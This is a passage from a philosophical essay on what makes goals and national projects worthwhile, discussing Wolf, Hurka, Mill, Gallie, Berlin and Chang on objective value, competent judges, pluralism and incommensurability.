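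The narrow form of perfectionism groups knowledge and achievement together because both develop capacities that are fundamental to human beings. This leaves the question of why it is good to develop those capacities. Wolf asks this of any view that bases meaning on human nature, since a creature's nature might as easily be belligerent as peaceable. If people turned out to have a natural talent for raiding their neighbours, a perfectionist would want to exclude it, but could not justify doing so by appealing to human nature alone. The broad form avoids this problem by leaving human nature out of the theory, but then nothing explains why its goods belong together.

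Perfectionists have more to say about achievement, and many doubtful goals are defended as achievements. According to *The Elements of Well-Being*, Hurka argues that achievements are more significant when they are extended and difficult. This seems to bring back the problem of long-distance spitting. Games are a good test of the idea because players make things difficult on purpose.

In *Games and the Good*, by Hurka and Tasioulas, Hurka relies on Bernard Suits's analysis of games. On this analysis, a game has a goal, such as getting a ball into a hole, and rules that forbid the most efficient means, such as dropping the ball in by hand. The players accept the rules because they want to reach the goal in only the permitted ways. Hurka argues that this structure gives games value on two grounds. The goal and the rules together make success difficult, and difficulty is a source of value. Players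 also choose the activity for its difficulty, which is the property that makes it good. Hurka concedes that the goal of a game is trivial in itself and places all the value in the process of reaching it.

Judging a goal only by its end state can miss what makes it worthwhile. A ball in a hole is worth nothing, but a golfer's final goal is to get it there by playing golf well, and that goal may be worthwhile. A critic who looks only at the end state will dismiss golf, and chess and mountaineering too.

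But the same reasoning may imply that some of the trivial goals are worthwhile. If the copyist refuses to use a photocopier because he wants the job to be laborious, he is playing a game in Suits's sense. Hurka could answer that copying takes patience but little skill, and so is not difficult in the way that matters. Sisyphus fails for a different reason: the stone always rolls back, so he never achieves anything. If it stayed at the top just once, he would have done something very difficult. That might be worth a little, since people in Scotland and the Basque Country lift heavy stones for sport. Perfectionism therefore gives a ranking of games and hobbies, with chess well above spitting, but no obvious point at which a goal becomes trivial.

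John Tasioulas replies in the same exchange that the primary good in playing games is play, not achievement. The disagreement matters for ordinary hobbies, since a clumsy weekend golfer achieves very little but may play as wholeheartedly as a champion. *Games and the Good Life* defends a pluralist view that includes both goods, which seems sensible because people value games for both. However, play is less help in telling worthwhile goals from trivial ones, because people can play at almost anything.

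Hurka (2019) limits what his argument can support. In a utopia, he says, people would build houses by carpentry and bricklaying because it takes skill, and they would spend their lives mainly playing games. But we do not live in a utopia, and we have independently important goals to pursue. Achievement is also only one good among others, including pleasure, understanding and love. His view therefore supports having chess clubs but would not justify a country in neglecting its hospitals to produce grandmasters.

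### Lists of objective goods

Some philosophers list what is good instead of looking for a single source of worth. *The Elements of Well-Being* describes a theory of welfare of this kind, which Derek Parfit named the objective list theory. Its list contains pleasure, friendship, autonomy, "knowledge of important matters" and "significant achievement".

In *Welfare, Meaning, and Worth* (2016), Smuts instead judges the worth of a life by a list. He thinks lives worth living are high, on balance, in goods such as pleasure, meaning, knowledge and loving relationships, and that some bads detract from a life's worth. In *Five Tests for What Makes a Life Worth Living* (2013), he distinguishes worth from welfare with the example of a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades. The soldier does not improve his welfare, but that does not show his life wasn't worth living.

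Smuts's theory is about whole lives. To apply it to goals, we would have to say that a goal is worthwhile if pursuing or achieving it brings enough of the listed goods. This handles hobbies quite well. A stamp collector enjoys himself, learns some history and geography, and may make lifelong friends at the stamp club, while the goldfish keeper gets pleasure but little else.

Including pleasure on the list creates a problem, because someone who smokes pot all day may have a great deal of it. A judge needs to know how much pleasure counts against the knowledge and love that the smoker misses. The qualifying words in the list for welfare cause a similar problem. A man who has counted the blades of grass in every park in London knows something nobody else knows, and the list excludes his knowledge only if we have already decided that it isn't important. Hurka's account of difficulty helps somewhat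 with "significant achievement", but we still need a test for "important matters".

It is even less clear what unifies the items. Smuts describes worth as a higher-level kind of value, which implies that all the goods contribute to the worth of a life but doesn't explain why these goods do. Moore, in a review of *Welfare, Meaning, and Worth*, reports that Smuts tests whether a life is worth living by asking whether a benevolent caretaker would allow it. To decide well, the caretaker must already know what is good for a life to contain. A list can therefore be correct and still, like Robert Kennedy's, give little help in judging a goal that isn't on it.

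### Fulfilment without objective value

An objective standard is hard to state, so we should ask whether we need one. Two commentators in Wolf's book think facts about human psychology can explain her cases.

The philosopher Nomy Arpaly says that no normal adult gets full satisfaction from keeping a goldfish. People who claim to are usually mistaken about the facts, for instance because they think the fish understands them. A woman who lived for her goldfish would lack close human company, never get better at anything demanding, and leave most of her abilities unused. We pity her because we don't believe she is fulfilled. Arpaly contrasts her with a boy who has a severe intellectual disability and works hard to learn to look after a goldfish. The task stretches his abilities, gives him something to be proud of, and brings other people to see the fish, so it can fulfil him and give his life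 meaning.

This explains a great deal, and it fits the earlier point about alternatives, since the child and the woman have different options. But Arpaly denies that the goldfish keeper exists, so we can't use her explanation to judge someone like Sarch's grass-counter, who is stipulated to be fulfilled.

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt appeals to "vital engagement", a relationship to the world that combines absorbed enjoyment with a sense that the activity matters to the person. He takes the idea from research in which Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi interviewed over a hundred eminent people about how they became so productive. Haidt's example is a student who loved horses. She went from riding lessons to competitions, chose her university for its riding team, studied the history of horses, and made most of her close friends through riding. Haidt says that racing lawnmowers and sitting on flagpoles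 do not lend themselves to this kind of engagement, so we don't need objective value to explain why they give less meaning.

Haidt supports the claim about lawnmowers by asking how many racers grew up reading about the history of lawnmowers and collecting them. He gives no figures, and some may have, since Southport in England has a lawnmower museum. If some people are vitally engaged with lawnmowers, he should accept that lawnmowers give their lives meaning, which seems reasonable.

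Vicious goals are a more serious problem. A Spartan soldier trained from boyhood, knew the history of his city's wars, and found his closest friends among the men he fought beside. Haidt quotes the historian William McNeill, who felt a "strange sense of personal enlargement" when drilling in the army. Sparta did extremely well by the test of vital engagement. It describes how deeply people are attached to a pursuit, but Aristotle objected to what Sparta's citizens were attached to.

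### Evers on standards and their status

The philosopher Daan Evers accepts that some lives are devoted to the wrong things, but denies that this requires objective value. In *Meaning in life and the metaphysics of value*, he distinguishes two views called subjectivism. Subjectivism about *meaning* is the view that a life is meaningful if the person living it has the right attitude to what she does. Subjectivism about *value* is the view that value judgements express people's attitudes, or that what has value depends on the standards or responses of individuals.

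The usual counterexamples, such as a woman whose purpose in life is to keep exactly 3,732 hairs on her head, count only against subjectivism about meaning. They suggest that a meaningful life contains some activities and not others, which leaves open what makes those activities valuable. Evers points out that the philosopher J. J. C. Smart was a utilitarian who thought that moral language expresses attitudes. Similarly, someone could believe that meaning requires helping other people and that this standard has no authority beyond the attitudes of those who hold it. That person can call Sisyphus's life meaningless however he feels about it, because she is applying her own standard.

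Wolf observes that people sometimes realize that a pursuit they loved was empty, and takes this as evidence that they can be mistaken about value. Evers replies that their old standards may be mistaken when judged by their new ones. He also thinks that requiring objective value conflicts with other things we believe. Most people are more confident that Darwin and Einstein had meaningful lives than that objective values exist. Many also think that creating beauty can make a life meaningful, although beauty seems to depend on people's responses. Objectivists could answer that producing experiences of beauty is objectively valuable, although what is beautiful is subjective. Evers admits that he has no decisive argument against Wolf.

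He is right about the counterexamples. A criterion of worth can be independent of the attitude of the person it judges without being independent of everyone's attitudes, so both subjectivists about value and their opponents can use the features discussed above. But if our standard depends on our own attitudes, then when the grass-counter rejects it, we can say only that he is mistaken by our standard, and he can say that we are mistaken by his. Wolf goes further and holds that a whole society can be wrong about what is valuable, but she has no theory of objective value to support this.

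### Wolf's reply to Arpaly and Haidt

At the end of her book, Wolf points out that Arpaly and Haidt have changed "fulfilment" to mean more than a feeling. A person is fulfilled if she really has love, challenge and company, but not if she falsely believes that she is loved. Wolf thinks this is a serious alternative that requires no objective values. But it makes meaning depend on satisfying human nature, so it faces her objection to narrow perfectionism. Meeting a person's natural needs may well be good for her without making her life admirable or a proper source of pride.

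The reply succeeds on the question of worth. Arpaly and Haidt explain what the goldfish keeper is missing, which is a fact about her welfare. The worth of her goal depends on whether a goldfish merits a lifetime of attention, and it might not even if she were missing nothing. The reply does not establish that objective values exist, since subjectivists of Evers's kind could ask the same question and answer it by their own standards.

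Haidt worries that someone might one day use a theory of objective value to declare his student's riding meaningless. Wolf answers that nobody has the authority to declare this. She also thinks it is good for riders to ask whether riding is worth their time, and for philosophers to ask the same about philosophy. If the student decided that riding was merely fun, she could keep doing it and find meaning in other parts of her life.

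Wolf then concedes that valuable activities can develop around an interest that is neutral at first, which changes her account more than she suggests. She says there is presumably nothing valuable about a group of people trying to throw a ball through a hoop while another group tries to stop them. Yet basketball has become an opportunity to develop skill and virtue and to build friendships, and people can coach it, teach it and write about it. She assumes that the haiku also began as an arbitrary form and became valuable because poets took it up.

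This accounts for games and hobbies better than any of the features Wolf considered earlier, and it explains why Haidt's student seems to be doing something worthwhile. It also means that people could make many trivial goals worthwhile by pursuing them together. A society of grass-counters, for example, could have leagues, coaches, historians and lasting friendships. Wolf should probably accept that their counting would then have some value, but insist that the value lies in the skill and friendship, not in the number of blades counted.

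But this kind of value does little to help a society choose what to organise itself around, since skill and friendship can develop around almost any shared pursuit. A society devoted to medicine would have them too, and its members would also be healthier.

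## Who judges, and why one criterion is read in different ways

Most people would say that a society devoted to medicine has chosen better than one devoted to counting blades of grass. Someone who distrusts such rankings may ask, "Who's to say?" Wolf answers, "No one in particular." She does not think professional philosophers, or any other group, have special expertise about which projects are valuable. Anyone may ask the question and try to answer it.

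She does think some answers are better than others. People form their first opinions about what is a waste of time in childhood, from lessons and experiences they did not choose. They can improve these opinions by defending them, trying new things and learning how people live elsewhere. She therefore expects people to judge better if they pool what they know. Their conclusions should stay tentative because people are fallible and new forms of value may appear, as they have in the arts.

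Pooling experience helps most when the judges have made different mistakes. Spartan elders could have discussed a life of soldiering for years without finding anything wrong with it, because they had all had the same upbringing. Wolf also recommends listening to the people who know an activity best, because they may be able to explain its value to outsiders. This is good advice, but people who have spent thirty years on an activity also have the most to lose by deciding that it was not worthwhile.

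### Biased judges and missing facts

"Who's to say?" can express two different worries. One is that the judges will be biased, and the other is that there is no fact for them to judge.

Wolf takes bias seriously and admits that her own examples reflect "bourgeois American values". Haidt thinks the values are narrower still, because Wolf's list of worthwhile activities (political and social causes, art, preserving natural beauty, developing one's potential) is what a politically liberal American would write. According to a summary from Oxford University Press, the philosopher Christine Vitrano similarly objects that Wolf wrongly assumes people share intuitions about worth, when one person finds training for a marathon fulfilling and another finds it wearisome and pointless. To avoid elitism, Vitrano would let individuals define fulfilment for themselves, though she requires a meaningful life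 to be a moral one.

Someone who hates running can still think it worthwhile to train for a marathon, so the marathon example shows that people enjoy different things, not that they disagree about what is worthwhile. Bias among judges also does not show that there is no right answer. A football referee may favour the home side, but that does not change whether the ball crossed the line. The remedy for bias is to have more judges, with different backgrounds. Some decisions cannot be left to individuals, such as whether a city council should build a concert hall.

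The second worry is more serious, since even a perfectly fair judge may have nothing to be right or wrong about. Westacott (1994), in *Some objections to an objectivist conception of intrinsic value*, argues against the philosopher G. E. Moore, who held that some things are good because of their own nature, whether or not anyone values them. Westacott imagines a world in which human psychology makes people regard everything that is good in this sense as bad, and asks how we know that we don't live there. Moore could reply that it is simpler to suppose that our judgements match the values in things. Westacott answers that it is simpler still to suppose that things contain no such values.

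Westacott also compares intrinsic value with an "intrinsic price". Someone who sells a house for $80,000 may complain that it was worth a lot more, but a price makes sense only where people buy and sell. Westacott sees no better reason to believe in values that exist apart from what people desire and value than to believe in intrinsic prices.

These arguments are a problem for Moore, but much less of one for Wolf, who finds views like his implausible and obscure. She claims only that a person can be mistaken about what is valuable, and the comparison with prices allows for such mistakes. A seller can be wrong about what her house will sell for, even though its price depends on what buyers will pay. The same could be true of worth, as Evers's argument suggested. We would then need to know whose responses count.

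### The individual, the community and the competent judge

Letting each person judge his own goals avoids giving offence, but it implies that nobody can be wrong about them, and some people clearly are. Wolf describes a new lawyer who thinks he is serving justice by defending an unscrupulous corporation, and a film star's assistant who comes to believe that satisfying her employer's whims is a matter of national significance. Onlookers make mistakes too, and Wolf imagines Bob Dylan's mother thinking that he was wasting his time with that guitar. Treating everyone as right about their own goals would mean rejecting her opinion, but it would also mean accepting the assistant's.

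Wolf doesn't think a community's approval is enough to make something worthwhile. If one person's valuing something doesn't make it valuable, she sees no reason why a group's endorsement should, and she thinks the history of art and morals shows that whole societies can be wrong. In her view, worth is unlike the market price of a house. One buyer may pay too much, but buyers as a whole can't be wrong about the price, because their offers set it. If worth were set the same way, the community would be the natural judge, and Aristotle's criticism of Sparta's purpose would have been false simply because the Spartans approved of it.

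A community's approval may still be evidence of worth. Wolf expects that almost anything many people have valued for a long time is valuable, since something must have held their attention, perhaps the challenge of the activity or the beauty of its object. She then has doubts, because many people also enter speed-eating contests and watch reality television. Her doubts are justified, since English crowds enjoyed bear-baiting for centuries, and this shows that it was exciting but not that it was worth doing.

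In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill argues that only people who have experienced two pleasures can judge whether one is better in kind, rather than just greater in amount. The better pleasure is the one that all or almost all of them decidedly prefer, leaving aside any feeling that they ought to prefer it. If they disagree, the majority decides and there is no appeal. Mill is confident that these judges prefer a life that uses their higher faculties. He says no intelligent person would agree to become a fool, even if convinced that the fool was more satisfied. He discounts the opinion of a fool who disagrees, because the fool knows only his own side of the question.

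This is better than a poll, since it excludes people who dismiss chess without having learned to play it. Mill adds that we rely on experienced judges even to compare amounts of pleasure or pain. Only someone who has had both toothache and gout can say which hurts more.

Yet many people who seem to know both kinds of pleasure choose the lower one. Mill attributes some of these choices to weakness, as when people ruin their health while knowing that health is the greater good. Others start out enthusiastic about noble things but become lazy. He thinks they have lost the capacity for the higher pleasures, which soon dies if a person's work and company don't exercise it, so they are no longer competent to judge.

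Mill may well be right that a man who has not opened a book for twenty years has lost the capacity to enjoy poetry. But if the only evidence of this loss is that the man now prefers cards to poetry, Mill is excluding him as a judge because of his preference, and the test is circular. Mill needs separate evidence, for example that the man can no longer follow a poem he used to know well. Rawls's grass-counter raises the same problem. He knows both mathematics and grass-counting and prefers counting grass. Mill could exclude him because he is unable to enjoy anything else, but most of the people who would outvote him have never spent a summer counting grass and might be unable to enjoy it.

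Qualified judges are even harder to find when the choice is between purposes for a whole society. The best witness about Sparta would have lived both there and elsewhere. Xenophon, an Athenian who spent years among the Spartans, praised their laws, but he may have been biased because they had given him an estate. Mill also asks his judges to ignore the moral attributes and consequences of the ways of living they compare, but much of the case for medicine rests on its consequences.

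### The dilemma of the ideal judge

One response is to imagine a better judge and say that something is valuable if a sufficiently rational, perceptive, sensitive and knowledgeable person would value it. Nobody has to find such a person, and we no longer have to worry about gifts of land. Wolf thinks this is more promising than relying on the community, but she raises a dilemma that also faced Sarch's ideal observer, which is that the judge's approval either makes things valuable or only detects their value.

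If approval makes things valuable, the obvious reason to prefer the ideal judge's approval to anyone else's is that the ideal judge knows more. But two judges who know all the same facts could differ in temperament, with one preferring a contemplative society and the other an adventurous one. We would then have to choose between them on some basis other than knowledge.

If approval only detects value, we still don't know what value is. This matters less to someone who only wants guidance, since people used thermometers long before physicists agreed about what heat was. But people could check a thermometer in melting ice, while we would have to check a judge of worth against clear cases, and a judge who was right about friendship and stone-rolling might still be unreliable about a mission to Mars.

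Wolf calls the objectivity of values "an unsolved problem in philosophy", or perhaps a cluster of them. She thinks that until somebody solves it, people can reasonably disagree about whole categories of activity, such as aesthetic expression or communion with nature, and about particular activities, such as cheerleading and analytic philosophy.

### Essentially contested concepts

Agreeing on a criterion might not solve that problem. Mill expected agreement about cases to follow, and called it "whimsical" to suppose that people who all accepted utility as the test of morality would never agree about what is useful. He argued that humanity has had its whole past to learn which actions make people happy. His argument is convincing for murder and theft, his own examples, but less so for building cathedrals.

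The philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, explains how people can share a concept and still disagree about how to apply it. He imagines a game like skittles in which the champions are the team that plays best, whatever the score. There are no official judges, so the team with the most supporters is the effective champion for the time being, but the other teams' supporters still insist that their own team is the true champion. All bowlers need some speed, direction, height, swerve and spin, but one team builds its style on speed and another on direction. Every team learned the game by imitating the same earlier players, whom Gallie calls the exemplar. Their supporters all admire how the exemplar played but disagree about which features of its play mattered most.

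Gallie calls a concept "essentially contested" if it works like "the champions" in this game. People must use it to praise some achievement, and the achievement must have several parts that they can reasonably rank in different orders. What counts as the achievement must also be open to unpredictable change as circumstances change. Finally, the people who use the concept must know that others use it differently, and must defend their own use against those other uses.

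Democracy is one of his real examples. Some people take it to mean mainly that a majority can choose and remove governments, others that all citizens have an equal chance of reaching political office, and others that citizens take a continuous part in political life. Each group can claim to follow the same long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality, and many different movements say the French Revolution inspired them.

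A critic may say that such a concept is merely confused. Perhaps one team is trying to bowl fast and the other to bowl straight, and they seem to disagree only because both use the word "champions". Gallie accepts that his conditions so far do not rule this out, so he adds two more. The rival uses must derive from an exemplar whose authority everyone accepts, and it must be plausible that the competition between them sustains or improves the original achievement. For example, the fast team might never have become so good without trying to win over the straight team's supporters. Gallie admits that this defence depends on the facts, since competition could also ruin the activity or do more harm than good. He suggests that rivalry over the word "democracy" may do more to inflame conflicts between nations than to improve democracy.

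Appealing to an exemplar is not quite enough to show that two groups are arguing about the same thing, because they can start from the same example and come to mean different things. A better test is to give each side its own word. If two people are arguing about the rules of "football" and one means soccer and the other rugby, using those separate names will end the argument. But if we replaced "the champions" with "the fastest" and "the straightest", the supporters could agree about who was fastest and still disagree about who was playing the game best.

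"Worthwhile" passes this test. If we used separate words for useful projects and demanding projects, a parliament would still have to decide which of them to pay for. The concept also meets most of Gallie's conditions. It lacks the single exemplar he requires, but clear cases such as caring for the sick may serve instead.

Gallie argues that a dispute can be endless without being irrational. There is no general principle for deciding which team has done best. But a wavering supporter of the straight team might watch the fast team play brilliantly and realise that speed was what he had admired in the exemplar all along. The same performance may shake other supporters of his team without converting them, so Gallie thinks it has logical force even for them. He also thinks the waverer's earlier beliefs can justify his conversion. He concedes that we may need psychology or history to explain why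 speed appeals to one group and direction to another.

### Two assessors and three national projects

Suppose the parliament of a rich country wants a national project for the next thirty years. It asks two advisers, Joan and Martin, to assess a cathedral, a crewed mission to Mars, and a national chess culture with a teacher in every school and a club in every town. They agree to call a project worthwhile if it is useful and demanding enough to justify its cost, although usefulness and difficulty have faults as a general test of worth. Joan approves of the cathedral and the chess, and Martin approves only of the Mars mission.

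They disagree partly about facts. Joan believes that chess lessons make children better at mathematics, and Martin doubts it. They could test this by introducing chess in randomly chosen schools a year before the others. Martin believes that the Mars mission will lead to new medical technology. They can look at what earlier space programmes produced, but no experiment will settle this before parliament votes. Evidence can in principle resolve factual disagreements, but it may come thirty years after the decision.

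Suppose the trial shows that chess does nothing for mathematics. Joan still says that chess is useful, because it gives lonely people company and children something absorbing to do. Martin counts only health, income and knowledge as useful, while she counts anything that makes people's lives better, including the beauty and consolation of a cathedral. They also disagree about "demanding", which Martin takes to mean close to the limit of what anyone can do and Joan takes to mean stretching the abilities of a great many people. The Mars mission would push a few thousand engineers and a small crew to their limits while everyone else watched, whereas the chess culture would challenge millions of people a little.

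Once they notice this, they can at least stop talking past each other. Joan can also ask Martin whether he thinks public parks are useful. If he says yes because people enjoy them and meet friends there, he must either count the same benefits in favour of chess or explain why chess is different.

Even if they then agree about everything each project offers, they may weigh its parts differently, as the supporters in Gallie's game do. Argument can still change someone's mind, but it can't force anyone to change. For example, Joan may have always admired the medieval cathedrals because their builders attempted higher vaults than anyone had built before. Martin can suggest that a mission to Mars has more in common with them than a new cathedral in an old style would. She might be persuaded, or she might decide that she really admired them for the worship and the stained glass.

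The advisers also compare the projects with different alternatives. Martin compares the cathedral with the hospitals that the same money would pay for, and Joan compares it with the office block that a developer will otherwise put on the site. For Mars, Joan thinks of robotic probes, which she expects to discover nearly as much for far less money, while Martin thinks of the missiles that the engineers would otherwise be designing. Most of this disagreement should disappear once they establish who is choosing, what the chooser could do with the money, and what the chooser is likely to do with it. For example, the hospitals are a relevant comparison if parliament is free to build them, but not if the money is a bequest for religious buildings.

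The last difference is about how much benefit a national purpose requires. Suppose they finally agree that a chess culture would bring modest benefits to a great many people at a low cost. Joan thinks this is enough to make it a national purpose, while Martin thinks it justifies a small grant to the clubs. The words "useful" and "demanding" do not specify how much benefit is enough. Joan can check whether Martin is consistent. If he wants a national opera for equally modest benefits, he needs to explain why he treats chess differently. If he would turn down the opera too, she has no further argument to give him, though Mill would advise her to take him to a chess club so that he can judge from experience.

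## Several values without a common measure

Joan and Martin could agree about everything each project offers and still weigh beauty, knowledge and company differently. If all three are amounts of one underlying good, at least one adviser has weighed them wrongly. But if they are separate goods with no common measure, perhaps neither adviser is mistaken, and parliament was wrong to expect a single answer.

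### Berlin's thesis

Isaiah Berlin thought that the goods really are separate. His *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) attacks the old belief that all the positive values people have held must in the end be compatible. Thirty years later, in a prize address that The New York Review of Books published, he divided this belief into three assumptions: that every genuine question has one true answer, that there is a dependable way to find it, and that the true answers all fit together. He had met these assumptions in most of the great philosophers he read as a student, and Machiavelli made him doubt the third.

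Machiavelli wanted a republic like Rome's, which needed proud, brave citizens who knew how to seize an opportunity. Christian virtues such as humility and the acceptance of suffering would not produce such a republic. As Berlin reads him, Machiavelli did not condemn the Christian virtues, but he thought nobody could combine the two moralities, and he recognised no higher criterion for choosing between them.

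Berlin's thesis has four parts:

1. People have many ultimate ends.
2. These ends can conflict.
3. Even in an ideal world, nobody could fully achieve all of them together.
4. Not all of them are commensurable.

The second claim is easy to accept, since money spent on a cathedral is not available for hospitals. But a richer country could build both, so this kind of conflict does not support the third claim. Machiavelli's case supports it better, because no amount of money would make a citizen humble and hungry for glory at once. Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, gives the example of a criminal whom it would be just to punish and merciful to forgive.

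In a later passage of his address, reprinted in *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, Berlin says it is "a conceptual truth" that some great goods cannot live together. His 1958 argument does not establish this. He says we have no guarantee in advance that all values harmonise, so we have to rely on ordinary experience, where we face choices between equally ultimate ends. Experience can show that values have often conflicted, but not that they must. The third claim is safer to defend case by case, by looking at what particular values require. Justice and mercy sometimes require opposite things, while health and knowledge mostly help each other.

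Berlin also blames the belief in a final harmony for a great deal of killing, because people who are certain of it can justify almost any sacrifice. This is a reason to fear such people, but not evidence that they are wrong about value. A monist also doesn't have to promise harmony. Someone who thinks pleasure is the only good can accept that one pleasure often rules out another, as when sleeping all morning means missing a swim.

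The fourth claim therefore needs an argument of its own. Berlin made this harder to see by using one word for two ideas. As Chang points out, he called values "incommensurable" when he meant that people could not fully realise both. (He also thought that pluralism supported individual liberty, which is a further step.)

### The monist's reply

A monist can reply that people do settle these conflicts, and not arbitrarily. Suppose a judge shortens a dying prisoner's sentence because she thinks mercy matters more than justice in this case. The monist argues that she must have compared the two in terms of some underlying value, and that if there is no such value, her decision was arbitrary.

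Berlin's answer is disappointing. Tucker, in *Two Kinds of Value Pluralism*, quotes him as saying that to decide rationally in such cases is to decide in the light of general ideals, the overall pattern of life of a group or society. Tucker objects that these are only the standards people happen to have, and that Berlin expects us to use them to compare our ends without comparing the values of those ends. The first objection is especially serious when the question is what a society should aim at, since a Spartan who consulted the overall pattern of Spartan life would have chosen war.

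Chang's *Introduction* to a 1997 collection of essays gives pluralists a better answer. She agrees with the monist that we always compare things in some respect, which she calls the *covering value*. Just as one stick cannot be greater than another except in length, mass or some other respect, one thing cannot simply be better than another. But most covering values have several contributory values. A department hiring a philosopher may compare the candidates' philosophical talent, which includes originality, insight and clarity of thought, without supposing that originality and clarity are amounts of the same thing. The judge can likewise ask which sentence would be best when a good sentence has to be both just and merciful.

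The covering value can also change from one choice to the next. The monist has moved from "we settle every conflict by appeal to some value" to "there is one value by which we settle every conflict". That is like concluding that because everyone has a mother, somebody is the mother of everyone. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Incommensurable Values* (2007), Henry Richardson calls the first claim *weak commensurability* (in each conflict there is some value by which to rank the options) and the second *strong commensurability* (it is the same value every time). A pluralist can accept the weak claim and reject the strong one.

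The monist may still ask why mercy counts for as much as it does in a good sentence. Pluralists have no formula that answers this, which is a weakness of their view, but monists may be no better off. The philosopher Michael Stocker argued that even pleasure has irreducibly different aspects, such as the sharp rush of good news and the long, lazy pleasure of an afternoon on the beach. A hedonist can't choose between these just by appealing to "more pleasure". Chang adds that more of a value is not always better, since a person can be too friendly.

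Some people think regret favours pluralism. Somebody who takes a thrilling job in a distant city may be right to take it and still lose the company of her friends, which the job can't replace. This is easier to explain if work and friendship are different goods, but it doesn't show that she couldn't compare them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, which Henrik Andersson and Nien-hê Hsieh revised in June 2025, gives the example of a person who may clearly prefer two scoops of vanilla ice cream to one of chocolate and still feel that the vanilla doesn't replace the chocolate.

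### Many good things, or many kinds of goodness

Pluralism is hard to define. If it meant that more than one thing is good in itself, everybody would be a pluralist, because even a pessimist must admit that more than one life is good. Tucker points out that changing the definition to "more than one *kind* of thing" doesn't solve the problem, since lives and possible worlds are different kinds of things and any plausible theory will count some of each as good.

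Tucker's solution is to ask what makes the good things good. A hedonist could explain a whole list of good things with one property, pleasure, because each entry would either be an episode of pleasure or contain one. G. E. Moore would have needed several properties, because he thought some things were good as pleasures, others as instances of beauty, and others as certain kinds of relationships. Tucker calls this *weak pluralism*, the view that more than one property makes things good.

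*Strong pluralism* is the view that there is more than one kind of goodness, and that we can't analyse these kinds in terms of each other or of some "super-value". Its defenders take inspiration from Aristotle, who said that honour, wisdom and pleasure are good in distinct ways. Tucker counts Berlin among these defenders.

On the weak view, the cathedral may be good because it is beautiful and the Mars mission because it adds to knowledge, but both projects have the same kind of goodness. There could then be a fact about which has more of it, even if nobody can find out. On the strong view, the two projects have different kinds of goodness, and there may be no such fact.

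Tucker thinks strong pluralism has serious drawbacks. A scale for two irreducible kinds of goodness would have to measure two different qualities. Adding them together does not help, since the sum of someone's temperature and IQ measures neither. He concludes that strong pluralists cannot tell anyone to maximise the good, and that it is unclear how they could act rationally when their ends conflict. Weak pluralism avoids both problems, and it is the only kind of pluralism that some popular arguments support. The philosopher John Kekes, for example, argues for strong pluralism by criticising hedonism and the theory that value lies in satisfying preferences. But Moore also rejected both theories, and he believed in only one kind of goodness.

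Tucker is right about Kekes. His assessment of strong pluralism's drawbacks is less secure, because he assumes that values without a common scale can't be compared at all, and says that defending this assumption would take him too far from his subject. If Chang is right that we can compare things without a common scale, the drawbacks are much less serious.

Weak pluralism is enough to show that a society can have several worthwhile purposes and that neither output nor pleasure is the only one. But it is compatible with a complete ranking of those purposes from best to worst, so anyone who denies that such a ranking exists needs a further argument.

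### Ranking without a unit

The Pythagoreans discovered that the side and the diagonal of a square are incommensurable, which means that no unit of length, however small, fits a whole number of times into both. The two lengths can still be compared, since the diagonal is visibly longer than the side.

Suppose a government can either end a famine or repaint its bridges a more attractive green. Ending the famine is better, but we can't say how many times better, because we have no unit for measuring both hunger and the appearance of a bridge. Two options are *incommensurable* if they lack a common unit of measurement, and *incomparable* if no comparison holds between them at all. Incommensurability is a problem for adding up a society's achievements in a weighted index, but it does not stop anyone from ranking them.

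Writers do not all use these words in the same way. Unlike Chang, the current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses "incommensurable" for two options when neither is better and they are not equally good.

In ordinary speech, "you can't compare them" often means that one thing is far better. The philosopher Joseph Raz describes the indignation people feel if somebody offers them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. He thinks people are capable of such companionship only if they regard it as incomparable with money. But if two things are incomparable, neither is better than the other. Chang objects that people who refuse to sell a friendship surely believe it is worth more than the money, so they have compared the two, and very confidently.

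People can also fail to compare two things because they have not said in what respect they are comparing them. Oranges are better than apples at preventing scurvy, although the two are the proverbial example of things that can't be compared. The Mars mission would probably teach us more than the cathedral would, and the cathedral would be better for ceremonies such as funerals. The comparison is difficult only when parliament asks which would be the better national purpose.

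### The small-improvement argument

The best-known argument that some options are neither better, worse nor equal uses an example from Raz, in which someone can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. In Chang's version, the improvement is an extra ten dollars of salary:

1. The clarinet career is neither better nor worse than the legal career.
2. The clarinet career with ten dollars more is better than the clarinet career without it.
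3. The clarinet career with ten dollars more is not better than the legal career.
4. Therefore the original careers were not equally good.

If two planks are equally long, adding a millimetre to one makes it longer than the other. Likewise, if the two careers were equally good, an extra ten dollars would make the clarinet career better. It does not seem to, so the careers were not equally good. Since neither was better than the other, none of the three familiar relations (better, worse or equally good) holds between them.

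The same seems true of the cathedral and the Mars mission. An adviser who can't say that either is better would hardly change her mind if the architect improved the cathedral by adding one small stained-glass window.

### Incomparability or parity?

Raz concludes that the careers are incomparable. This follows if "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only ways two options can compare, as most people have assumed. It also fits Berlin's view that no single scale can rank ultimate ends.

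It is hard to explain how anyone could have a good reason for choosing between incomparable options. Chang thinks that a choice is justified only if some comparison supports it, so nobody could justify choosing either career over the other. Raz thinks that we use reason to determine which options are eligible, then choose among those by an act of will. Amartya Sen requires only that the chosen option is not worse than any other. If Raz or Sen is right, parliament could justify choosing either the cathedral or the Mars mission.

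Chang thinks this permission could be dangerous. Suppose someone swaps a cup of hot tea for a cup of coffee, then swaps the coffee for a cup of lukewarm tea. If the coffee is incomparable with both cups of tea, each swap is permitted, but she ends up with worse tea. A parliament could similarly give up a large cathedral for a Mars mission, then give up the mission for a smaller cathedral. John Broome answers that this is not irrational if the chooser repudiates the first decision when making the second, although endorsing both at once would be puzzling. Large projects also give the chooser reasons to continue, because a half-finished cathedral or rocket is worth little.

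Chang believes in a fourth relation, which she calls *parity*. Two options are on a par if they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. Her argument begins with Mozart and Michelangelo. Some people say we can't compare their creativity because music and the visual arts are too different. Chang asks them to imagine Talentlessi, a very bad painter. Mozart is obviously more creative than Talentlessi, yet Talentlessi shows the same contributory values of creativity as Michelangelo, such as technical skill, to a much lower degree. If the difference between music and painting doesn't prevent us from comparing Mozart with Talentlessi, it can't by itself prevent us from comparing him with Michelangelo.

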